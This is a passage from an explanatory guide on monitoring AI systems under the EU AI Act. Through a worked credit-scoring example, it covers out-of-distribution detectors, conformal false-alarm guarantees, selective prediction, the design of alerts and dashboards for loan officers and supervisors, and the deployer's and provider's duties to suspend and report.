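One unusual application among 1,000 barely changes the statistics that drift tests compare, but a loan officer still has to decide on it. If the provider never tested the system on anyone like this applicant, the 92% accuracy stated in the instructions for use doesn't show how accurate the system is for her. Researchers call her application an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike the data that the provider used to train and test the system. Simple rules can flag such inputs, as can a detector that learns what ordinary applications look like.

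### Rules taken from the instructions for use

Plain rules are the cheapest option. The provider can turn the purpose and input specifications in the instructions for use into automatic checks:

| What the instructions say | Rule | Example of a flagged case |
|---|---|---|
| The system is for consumer loans between €1,000 and €50,000 | Flag any other purpose or amount | A baker who wants a loan for a new oven |
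| It is for applicants whose income comes from employment | Flag any other source of income | A self-employed plumber |
| Annual incomes in the tests ran from €6,000 to €250,000 | Flag any income outside this range | A yearly income of €24,000 read as monthly, which becomes €288,000 a year |
| Every test applicant had at least one credit account in the country | Flag an empty or missing credit history | Someone who moved to the country last year |

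The loan officer can see at once why a rule flagged a file and which entry to check. The rules don't require data on whether loans were repaid, and the bank can test them in minutes with made-up applications.

Range checks miss errors that stay within the range. If a yearly income of €12,000 is read as monthly, it becomes €144,000 a year, which passes. Range checks also miss odd combinations, such as a 23-year-old who has spent 15 years in the same job. A system with 40 features has 780 pairs of features, and nobody will write a rule for each.

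Narrow ranges also cause many false alarms. If each of the 40 ranges excluded the most extreme 1% of ordinary values, and the features were independent, the rules would flag 33% of ordinary applications. If each excluded 0.1%, they would still flag about 39 a day. The provider should therefore base the ranges on what it tested and what is plausible, and leave out old data errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give some support for this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They studied a monitor that draws boxes around a neural network's internal values for its training images and flags whatever falls outside. When they left out images the network had misclassified, the boxes became tighter, and the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77% with hardly any loss of precision.

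### An applicant with a foreign credit file

Suppose the scoring system uses this simple invented formula:

log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 0.4 × income (in €10,000) + 0.1 × years in job − 1.2 × missed payments

The probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), and the bank approves applicants whose probability is 85% or more. An engineer whose employer transferred her from abroad earns €42,000 and has been with the firm for six years. She missed two loan payments in her home country, but the bank doesn't receive her credit file from that country, so the field for missed payments is blank, and the software fills it with a zero.

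Her log-odds are 0.5 + 1.68 + 0.6 − 0 = 2.78, which gives a probability of 94%. With the two missed payments included, her log-odds would have been 0.38, which gives 59%. The bank approves a loan it would have refused if it had seen the whole file. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no warning.

A threshold that flags predictions with a confidence below, say, 65% would miss her, because the model's confidence is 94%. The range rule flags her because she has no credit account in the country, but it has to run on the original application, before the software replaces blanks with zeros.

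The rule would also have flagged a newcomer who had never missed a payment. The loan officer should therefore respond to a flag by asking for the foreign file. Refusing the loan because of a flag would penalise people for having moved.

### Four kinds of learned detector

A learned detector scores how unusual an application is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It can find combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

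The simplest method uses the model's own confidence, the larger of its probabilities for repayment and default. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and found that correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong predictions or predictions on unfamiliar inputs. But they warned that these probabilities are a poor measure of real confidence, because the exponential function in the formula readily produces values close to 100%. If someone typed the engineer's income as €500,000, her log-odds would exceed 20 and the model would put her probability of repayment at almost 100%.

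Distance detectors compare an application with past ones. One version takes the average distance to the ten most similar past applications. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the average while allowing for features that usually rise together. If age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.8, an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.05. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average in age but one below in length of credit history has a distance of 3.16. Many middle-aged newcomers would fit this second description, and no range rule would flag either value alone.

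The weakness of distance is that it also rises for ordinary people who are new to the system. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that sorts listings into product categories. A detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category and flag a listing in an unknown one. The researchers tested eight detectors on tables of data, using models that predict from labelled examples without further training. When the ordinary test cases came from new sources instead of familiar ones, every detector's AUC for telling unfamiliar cases from ordinary ones fell by 0.05 to 0.16. Confidence had the same weakness. In one dataset, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for unknown classes, so a confidence threshold would tend to flag known classes from new sources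 before unknown classes.

Wu and colleagues remove whole groups from the examples, score them as if they were new, and use those scores as the standard for ordinary newcomers. On a benchmark they built themselves, their detector, which combines distances and confidence, beat 16 others. A provider with twenty client banks could do the same by leaving out one bank at a time.

A density model estimates how common applications like this one are and flags the rarest. But a high density doesn't mean that a case is typical. If 40 features were independent and followed a bell curve, an applicant who was exactly average on all of them would have the highest density, even though real applicants would lie about 6.3 standard deviations from that point and practically none would be near it. The model would therefore not flag a fraudster who entered the average for every field.

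The fourth kind measures disagreement between several models trained separately on the same task. Suppose two models give one applicant probabilities of 95% and 55%, while both give another 75%. The average is 75% for both applicants, but only the first should worry the loan officer. A common measure subtracts the models' average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) from the entropy of their average prediction. The result is 0.17 bits for the first applicant and zero for the second. This measure fails for the engineer if all the models receive the same zero for missed payments, because they may then agree on a wrong answer.

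### What a 95% threshold means

Providers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary cases pass. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% but does not determine how many unfamiliar cases the detector flags. If nearly all of the bank's 1,000 daily applications are ordinary, the detector raises about 50 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes more than eight hours. A threshold that passes 99% would cut the false alarms to about ten a day, but it would let more unfamiliar cases through.

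Conformal methods put a guarantee on the false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version for detecting outliers. The provider sets aside n ordinary applications that it did not use to train the detector, and calculates for each new one

p = (1 + number of set-aside cases that are at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

If n is 999 and 30 of those cases are at least as unusual, p is 31/1,000, or 3.1%. A bank that flags everything with a p of 5% or less will flag an ordinary application at most 5% of the time. This holds for any detector, however poor, if the new ordinary applications and the set-aside ones are exchangeable. Exchangeable roughly means that they come from the same population in no particular order, an assumption that drift breaks.

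The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of cases that the provider might have set aside, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out. With one particular set of 1,000, the bank could easily get anywhere from 37 to 64 false alarms a day. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with a stated probability. To be 90% sure that the rate is at most 5%, the bank would flag only applications more unusual than the 41st most unusual of the 1,000, instead of the 50th.

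Neither version limits the number of misses. A program that flagged 5% of applications at random would meet the guarantee too, so the provider still has to show that its detector finds unfamiliar cases.

### Whether detection is possible in principle

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm that sees only ordinary data can, in general, learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. The reason is clearest when ordinary and unfamiliar cases overlap. For example, a bank application made with a stolen identity may match a genuine one in every field. Whether the bank should flag such an application depends on how common the fraud is, which the system cannot learn from training data that contains no fraud.

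The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection can be impossible even without overlap, and concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. It also shows that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the ordinary ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can have no fixed upper limit. The absence of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar cases is still not enough, but detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates them. The algorithm then accepts every case within that distance of a past one, much as a distance detector does. Detection can also be learnable without such a gap if the data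 vary smoothly.

Some differences in credit scoring are clear-cut, such as whether an applicant has a domestic credit file. Others are gradual, with no clear gap between applicants with 11 months of credit history and those with 13. The provider seldom knows the size of any gap, so the theory cannot be used to certify a commercial detector. It still suggests writing a rule for clear-cut differences and expecting little from a learned detector for gradual ones.

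### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors rather than unfamiliar cases. Unfamiliarity is only a rough substitute for error, because a model may be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about an ordinary one. When the researchers brightened a set of photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that flagged all the brightened images would have rejected four correct answers for every error.

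They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of datasets and networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed things the network had no label for, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. It did worse when they distorted or attacked the images.

For the bank, the figure could be much worse. Suppose that ten of the day's 1,000 applications are unfamiliar, and the system misjudges all ten and 8% of the other 990. It would make about 89 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would catch ten of them, or 11%.

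Later work has adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This definition suits lending better, because whether a prediction about a single borrower turns out wrong is partly a matter of chance. Of 100 applicants who each have a 90% probability of repayment, about ten will default, and no monitor can identify them in advance.

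Guérin and colleagues are right about how to test a monitor. Before release, the provider should run its detector on past borrowers and report the share of errors it catches, as well as the share of unusual files it catches. But if the provider never tested the system on people with foreign credit files, nobody knows how accurate it is for them. Until it is known whether these applicants repay, anyone checking the system can measure only how unfamiliar their files are, and an overseer has good reason to want a warning when a file is unfamiliar.

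The two aims may need different tools. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced method consistently beat plain confidence at finding misclassified images of familiar kinds, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reached a similar result across a range of realistic failures. However, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reported that combining several models can rank cases better than plain confidence. The bank could use confidence to find ordinary applicants the system is unsure about, and rules to find the engineer.

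### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods go wrong because they measure the wrong thing, not just because they are poorly tuned. Confidence shows whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to choose, and distance between a model's internal features shows whether those features are unusual. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different population. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs.

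Their experiments show both kinds of mistake. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. In tests of 14 image models, confidence-based detectors with a 95% threshold missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. But ordinary photographs that showed several objects looked suspicious because more than one label was correct.

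Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Adding distance and confidence scores together helped with some models and datasets but not others. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outside images lowered its accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images by more than ten percentage points. Disagreement between plausible models became less useful as the training data grew, because the models converged. An extra class for "anything else" worked only when the unfamiliar test images resembled the unfamiliar images used in training. Density models fail because judging whether a case comes from elsewhere requires comparing how common it is among ordinary cases with how common it is among unfamiliar ones, and these models estimate only the first.

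Most of this evidence concerns images, and the criticism applies less to rules. The loan officer needs to know whether the applicant has a domestic credit file, and a rule can check this directly in the application. The criticism is a strong reason not to rely on a learned detector alone, though a detector may still find some strange cases that no rule covers.

### Letting the system abstain

In selective prediction, the system decides only the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person, so no one has to define what counts as unfamiliar. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose the bank refers the 100 least certain of 1,000 applications to loan officers, and the system would have misjudged 30 of them. Coverage is then 90%. The system makes 50 errors in the remaining 900 cases, so the selective risk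 is 5.6%, compared with 8% if it had decided all 1,000.

A provider can back this with a guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which uses past cases to choose a setting that keeps the expected loss on new cases below a chosen limit. The loss must have an upper bound and must only rise or only fall as the setting increases. Like conformal outlier detection, the method assumes exchangeability, but it also needs labels, which the bank gets late and only for approved applicants.

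The guarantee fails when the population changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested selective prediction on CLINC, a set of user queries that includes some outside the system's scope. When these out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of the total, the precision of an unchanged policy fell to 75%. Adjusting for the new mix restored precision to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of queries. A change in the relation between queries and correct answers did more damage. At a severity of 10%, recalibrating with new labels led the system to answer no queries.

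*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* observed a similar decline in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital. As the new data moved further from the old, the classifiers got worse at separating easy cases from hard ones and became confidently wrong. Abstention still has theoretical support. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee that holds under any shift requires either assumptions about the data or permission to leave some cases undecided. But a bank that refers every foreign applicant to its loan officers needs enough officers to review those applications.

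### How detectors perform in tests

The closest tests to the credit example use hospital records. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors on tables of data about intensive care patients. When the unfamiliar patients came from a different database, the best detectors were almost perfect (AUCs close to 1). When the researchers treated patients over 70 as ordinary and younger ones as unfamiliar, almost every detector was close to guessing, although a rule that read the patient's age would have separated the two groups perfectly. For two of the three types of model, some confidence-based detectors did worse than guessing on one of the databases, because the models were more confident about the unfamiliar patients.

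*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,446 tabular datasets for testing outlier detection, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. A provider can now test a detector on a much wider range of tables, but it still needs tests on loan applications.

Recent image detectors show the same pattern as the hospital records. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on images and text, had an AUC of 0.97 on photographs of textures and missed 18% of them at the 95% threshold. On unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones, its AUC was 0.84 and it missed 61%. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that most did worse when a foreign object didn't resemble the part of the image that mattered for the task. In pictures of reddish skin lesions,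 for example, one detector found red ink marks more easily than black ones.

Faults in the tests can distort such figures in either direction. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set contained a class from the training data, and fixing this raised the AUC from 0.33 to 0.91. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traced an apparent improvement to a detector that had learned to recognise one set of unfamiliar images. The improvement disappeared when the researchers kept that whole set out of the tuning. A provider should therefore test its detector on kinds of applicant that were not used to choose the method or the threshold.

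A flag from a learned detector also gives little indication of what is wrong, unlike a rule that reports a specific reason such as "no domestic credit file". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors gave much the same scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) partly addresses this with a detector that also produces a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that helps to explain the flag.

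### Language models

Unfamiliar cases are much harder to define for a language model. Its training text may cover almost every subject, and firms that build products on the model often don't know what that text contained. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a 95% threshold, confidence-based detectors missed at least 92% of the examples from two other collections. One of these collections, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three answers, so many of the missed examples may not have needed a warning.

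Newer work tends to start from the task instead. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) covers language models that choose from a fixed set of options. It aims to keep the error rate on the cases the model answers below a limit as conditions change, and to update the model only when doing so improves accuracy on new kinds of cases without reducing it on earlier ones. It needs batches of labelled cases during use, so it would be a poor fit for lending.

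A system can also remain too confident when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Gemini, Google's family of models, on questions about videos and then removed two thirds of the frames. The model's confidence changed only modestly. Similarly, the blank in the engineer's file did not make her score any less confident.

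A provider can still define the scope of a product built on a language model by listing what it tested. If the bank used such a product to summarise applicants' bank statements, the instructions could name the languages, banks and number of months the tests covered. The software could then flag a statement in another language, or a file with two months of statements instead of six, before the model wrote a fluent summary of it.

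## Building dashboards and alerts that overseers can act on

A flag on an unusual application or a chart of falling approval rates helps only if someone reads it and has time to respond. The provider therefore has to decide who sees each signal and how many signals that person can handle in a day.

### Two jobs, two screens

In the credit example, the loan officer reviews single applications and needs a warning while the file is open. A supervisor in the bank's risk department watches the system as a whole and needs trends. For the engineer whose credit file is abroad, a useful warning to the loan officer would be:

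> This applicant has no credit file in this country. The system scored her as if she had never missed a payment. Ask for her foreign credit file before you decide.

A warning that read "anomaly score 0.87" would leave the loan officer to guess what was wrong. The two screens need different content:

| | Loan officer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can I rely on the score for this applicant? | Does the system still work as the provider promised? |
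| Main display | The application, the score, and any warning next to the entry that caused it | Weekly approval rates by group, score bands, overrides and expert reviews |
| Comparison | The limits in the instructions for use | The same figures in a reference period, with the number of cases and the range that chance would explain |
| Possible actions | Correct an entry, ask for a document, override the score, report a fault | Open the files behind a figure, order more reviews, contact the provider, suspend the system |
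| Distractions | Drift statistics, server load, accuracy to one decimal place | Warnings about single cases, unless many have the same cause |

AESIA recommends an interface that clearly shows when an indicator leaves its expected range and lets supervisors search the records behind it. But some of the 27 indicators on its lists, such as memory use and room temperature, belong on a screen for the IT department. A supervisor who saw all 27 on one page could easily overlook the approval rate for applicants under 25.

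The loan officer's screen should not show a green tick on applications without a warning, because the system will still get some of them wrong and a tick would encourage her to stop checking them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with much the same three layers of oversight that Baum and Laux suggest, covering single decisions, aggregate patterns and compliance. Overseers who watch aggregate patterns can also have the system retrained or redesigned. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

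Information should also pass between the layers. In the framework, someone who finds a risk she cannot fix raises it with the next layer. At the bank, she could do this with a "report a fault" button beside the score. A single misread income is a case-level failure, but five reports of misread incomes in one morning suggest a broken data feed, and only the supervisor would see all five.

According to Gaube and colleagues, people can monitor a system only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The supervisor has the information he needs to detect the fall in approvals among under-25s only if the software breaks down approvals by age. He will probably miss the fall if the breakdown is on the fourth tab, and he cannot interpret it unless he knows that a 50% approval rate was normal.

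### What people asked for after checking an AI's grades

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people oversee an AI and then design a better screen for the job. They held four workshops with three participants each, all students or researchers in computer science or psychology who had graded tests before. The participants had 20 minutes to check the points that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had given to 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

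Most participants started grading every answer themselves and comparing their result with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient, and participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits. The groups later preferred to check a selection, such as answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, or answers from students just below the pass mark. One participant focused on students the AI might wrongly fail, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

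The groups then drew their ideal screens on paper. All of them added ways to sort or group the answers, for example by the AI's confidence. Two groups left out the "accept" button for single answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task, so that nobody would feel they had to judge every answer. Another idea was to show the AI's average confidence for each type of exercise, which might show its strengths better than a separate figure for every answer.

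Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on work design to produce 12 design considerations, including a clear role, feedback on the effect of corrections and a manageable workload. They do not present these as rules, because a feature can backfire. For example, a running count of unchecked answers may lead people to go back to regrading everything. One group wanted a chatbot with a human name and appearance, which may make overseers too trusting.

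These workshops are good evidence that overseers easily slip back into doing the original task, but weak evidence for any particular screen, since the designs existed only on paper and nobody measured whether they helped people find more errors. Sorting by confidence would have put the engineer's file near the bottom of the loan officer's list, because the system was 94% confident about her, so a bank that sorts files this way should mix in some random ones. Leaving out the "accept" button would suit the supervisor, who samples files, better than a loan officer who has to decide on every application in her queue.

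Controlled studies of monitoring dashboards seem to be rare. Faas and colleagues found only a few studies that had applied research on work design to screens for AI oversight. Gaube and colleagues list how to choose and present signals among the field's open challenges. Until there is better evidence, a provider should test its screens with working loan officers before release.

### How many alerts are right

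Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 applications are of a kind the system was not built to judge. A detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. The loan officers therefore receive 65 alerts, of which 16 (about 25%) are correct.

In general, if b is the share of cases outside the system's competence, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

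h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

If only two such applications arrive instead of 20, the detector flags 1.6 of them on average, along with about 50 ordinary ones. Only 3% of its alerts are then right, even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as before. If the provider reports only those two rates, the bank can't predict how many of the alerts its staff see will be right. The provider should also state how common such applications were in its tests, and the bank should check whether they are similarly common among its own customers.

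Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the hit rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%:

| Threshold | Cases outside competence | Alerts a day | Right | Missed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (80% and 5%) | 20 | 65 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Strict (60% and 1%) | 20 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 55% |
| Loose (80% and 5%) | 2 | 52 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Strict (60% and 1%) | 2 | 11 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 11% |

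The best way to compare the thresholds is to count the extra alerts needed to find each additional case. With 20 such cases a day, the loose threshold adds 43 alerts and finds four more cases, or one for every 11 extra alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, finding each additional case takes just under two hours. With two such cases a day, the bank would have to check about 100 extra alerts to find one more, which would take almost 17 hours. That much work would be hard to justify for a small consumer loan, but it might be reasonable for a system that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

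### Alert fatigue, tiers and staffing

These figures hold only if someone reads every alert. People tend to stop responding when too many alerts turn out to be false or unimportant, which is called alert fatigue. If the loan officers read only half of the loose threshold's 65 alerts, they would find eight of the 20 cases. They would find 12 by reading all 22 of the strict threshold's alerts. The loose threshold finds more cases only if they read more than three quarters of its alerts.

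Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms a loan officer will tolerate. Even the study of the sepsis alerts that the Michigan hospital paused did not measure how often staff ignored them. A bank can collect its own evidence by logging whether a loan officer opened each alert, how long she spent on it and what she changed. If her time per alert falls from ten minutes to one while the share of correct alerts stays the same, she has probably stopped checking them properly.

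The bank can also use both thresholds and treat the alerts differently:

- Hold: if an application passes the strict threshold or breaks a rule from the instructions for use, the bank does not decide on it until a loan officer has checked it.
- Sample: the 43 applications between the two thresholds go on a list, and an analyst checks ten of them a day. She would find about one real case a day.
- Record: everything else stays in the log, where the supervisor can count it.

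This arrangement interrupts the loan officers 22 times a day instead of 65, plus any rule flags that the detector did not raise. It also gives the supervisor an early sign of trouble, because the sample list will grow if the number of unusual applicants rises.

There must be enough staff to check the alerts. Checking 65 alerts at ten minutes each takes almost 11 hours, so two people with six free hours each would have barely enough time. But 65 is only the average, and through chance alone there would be 79 or more alerts on about one day in 40, which would take over 13 hours to check. One person could check only 36 a day, and 145 alerts would be waiting by the end of the first week. The provider should include this calculation in the instructions because the bank knows its own staffing but not the detector's error rates, which the provider does know.

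### A sudden jump and a slow decline

Some alerts are easy to set. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump goes from 45 predictions a minute to 3,640, and any limit from 100 to 3,000 would catch the jump. The supervisors receive an email or text message, examine the records and find that the fault affects a single device, which needs an on-site inspection.

Even a simple alert needs a correct baseline. Elsewhere in the same guide, AESIA gives the pump's normal range as 90 to 180 predictions a minute. With those limits, the pump's ordinary rate of 45 would trigger an alert every minute. The error is harmless in a guide, but a provider could make the same mistake by copying a range from a document without checking it against the working system.

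A slow fall in accuracy is much harder to catch with an alert. Suppose the scoring system's accuracy drops by a quarter of a percentage point a month, from 92% to 89% after a year. An alert set at 88% would take at least 16 months to sound, even if the bank knew the true accuracy every day. In the first year, the system would make about 5,500 more wrong decisions than at a steady 92%.

The history of results that AESIA recommends would show this decline, and marking each new version of the model would help the supervisor find the cause. At fixed intervals, perhaps once a quarter, he should also compare the latest results with those from the bank's first months, whether or not an alert has sounded.

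### Who investigates

Every alert needs an owner, a deputy and a deadline. Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors which signals, how they assess the risk, when they escalate and what they may do. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps on paper, but the exercise does not show that organisations using it catch more failures.

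Suppose the supervisor receives an alert that the approval rate for under-25s has fallen to 40%. He should first check the figure, since a fault in the count is quicker to find than a fault in the model. He and an analyst then open 30 of the refused files and find that a data supplier has changed the format of a field. He asks the provider whether other banks have the same problem. In the meantime, loan officers could decide the 60 applications from under-25s that the system refuses each day, which would take ten hours a day at ten minutes per file.

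He should send the provider a report that an outsider can follow. AESIA's outline for the pump covers the system, the abnormal behaviour, when it began, how many devices it affects and what the supervisors have done so far, with room for the settings at the time, a log extract and the supervisors' notes. The bank can write the system description in advance.

### When the deployer must inform or suspend

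The table shows the minimum the law requires next. It combines the deployer's duties in Article 26(5) with the provider's duties in Articles 20 and 73.

| Situation | Who must act | What the Act requires | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring produces information relevant to the provider | Deployer | Inform the provider | No time limit |
| There is reason to think that normal use may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Deployer | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | Without undue delay |
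| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| There is reason to think that the system breaches the Act | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers | Immediately |
| The provider learns that the system presents such a risk | Provider | Investigate the causes and inform the authorities | Immediately |
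| A serious incident occurs | Provider | Report it to the authority | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a low bar for suspension. The bank needs only reason to consider that using the system in line with the instructions may result in a risk, not proof of harm. If the supervisor has confirmed that a data fault is leading the system to refuse creditworthy young people, the bank would struggle to argue that it has no such reason. Having loan officers review the refusals reduces the harm, but the Act requires the bank to suspend "the use of that system" and does not mention a partial suspension.

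A bank without a fallback will hesitate to do this. At half an hour per application, handling 1,000 applications a day would take more than 80 loan officers. The bank should therefore keep an older scoring model or a simple set of rules ready, and practise switching to it.

AESIA's monitoring guide misleadingly links suspension to cases in which the deployer cannot contact the provider, whereas Article 26(5) requires suspension whenever the risk condition holds. If the deployer cannot reach the provider after a serious incident, the deployer must report the incident itself, as AESIA's guide to serious incidents (2025) correctly explains. The supervisor should therefore have contact details for both the provider and the authority.

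Under a special rule, banks fulfil the "monitoring obligation" in Article 26(5) by complying with EU rules on internal governance. The duties to inform and to suspend are in the same subparagraph, so a bank might argue that the special rule covers them too. The narrower reading is more convincing, because the text mentions only monitoring and the other duties protect applicants in ways that governance rules may not. A cautious bank would follow its banking rules for routine monitoring and still suspend and report as Article 26(5) requires.

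### When the provider must correct or report

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to act as soon as it has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate together with the deployer that reported it. This is another reason for the supervisor to save the logs and affected files before anyone changes the software.

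A serious incident is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the usual 15-day reporting limit falls to ten days after a death and to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, retraining the scoring model and deleting the old version could destroy the evidence.

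The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and a loan refused because of a wrong credit score as an example of indirect causation. However, it limits reports about fundamental rights to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, such as when a credit system excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods.

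One wrongly refused loan would therefore not normally require a report. The fall in approvals for under-25s is harder to classify. The system refuses ten more young people a day, or 3,650 a year, but it still approves 40 out of 100. Whether the provider must report this depends on whether the refusals break a rule against discrimination and whether they count as large-scale. The draft's section on fundamental rights gives no number for "large-scale". The provider could ask the authority early, since the 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

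If the bank built the system itself, two rules may reduce its work as a provider. It can integrate post-market monitoring into the systems it already has under financial services law, if those systems protect people equally well. If EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the bank, Article 73(9) means it only has to report breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. These are the most likely serious incidents for a credit-scoring system, so the exception will not reduce the bank's reporting much.

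The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other Annex III uses, while the site's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. The earlier date may have little practical effect until the main rules for high-risk systems apply, but providers should still set up their reporting process before December 2027.

### How alerts stop working

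Dashboards often go unread because nothing happens when someone ignores them. AESIA recommends sending alerts through several channels and sending regular messages that the system is working normally. Without these messages, a supervisor couldn't tell whether a lack of alerts meant that the system was working or that the monitoring software had crashed. But a daily "all is well" email will soon go unread too. A weekly message would be better, and supervisors could show that they had read the figures by replying with one sentence about the one that changed most.

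Alerts can also lack an owner even when the paperwork is complete. For technical documentation, AESIA asks for a list of all alerts and the indicators that trigger them, and a separate list of monitoring tasks with the person responsible for each. A provider could complete both lists without making anyone responsible for a particular alert. Providers can fix this by assigning each alert to a named person, rather than a shared email address, and having the software pass it to a deputy if that person has not responded by the deadline.

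The most tempting mistake is to raise a threshold because the alerts are annoying. In the example with 20 unusual applications a day, moving from the loose threshold to the strict one cuts alerts by two thirds but raises the number of missed cases from four to eight. Staff notice the drop in alerts at once, but nobody sees the extra misses. The change may still be right, especially if the loan officers were ignoring most of the alerts. Whoever makes it should record the reason and the expected number of misses, and the provider should approve it.

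The bank can then check a sample of applications that raised no alert. If an analyst reads 20 a day, she will find a missed case about once every 12 working days with the loose threshold and once every six with the strict one. If she finds them much more often, the detector is missing more than the provider's tests suggested, and the bank should lower the threshold again or ask the provider for a better detector.

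## Whether people detect AI failures

Every warning and chart described so far depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Field studies and experiments suggest that people are fairly good at noticing failures that are visible or that contradict other information they have. They often miss wrong outputs that look finished and plausible, and they tend to feel confident afterwards.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

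*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is an encouraging field study from before much of this research turned to language models. It examined how staff at a child maltreatment hotline decided which reports needed a closer look after the hotline introduced an algorithm that displayed a risk score for each report. When the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

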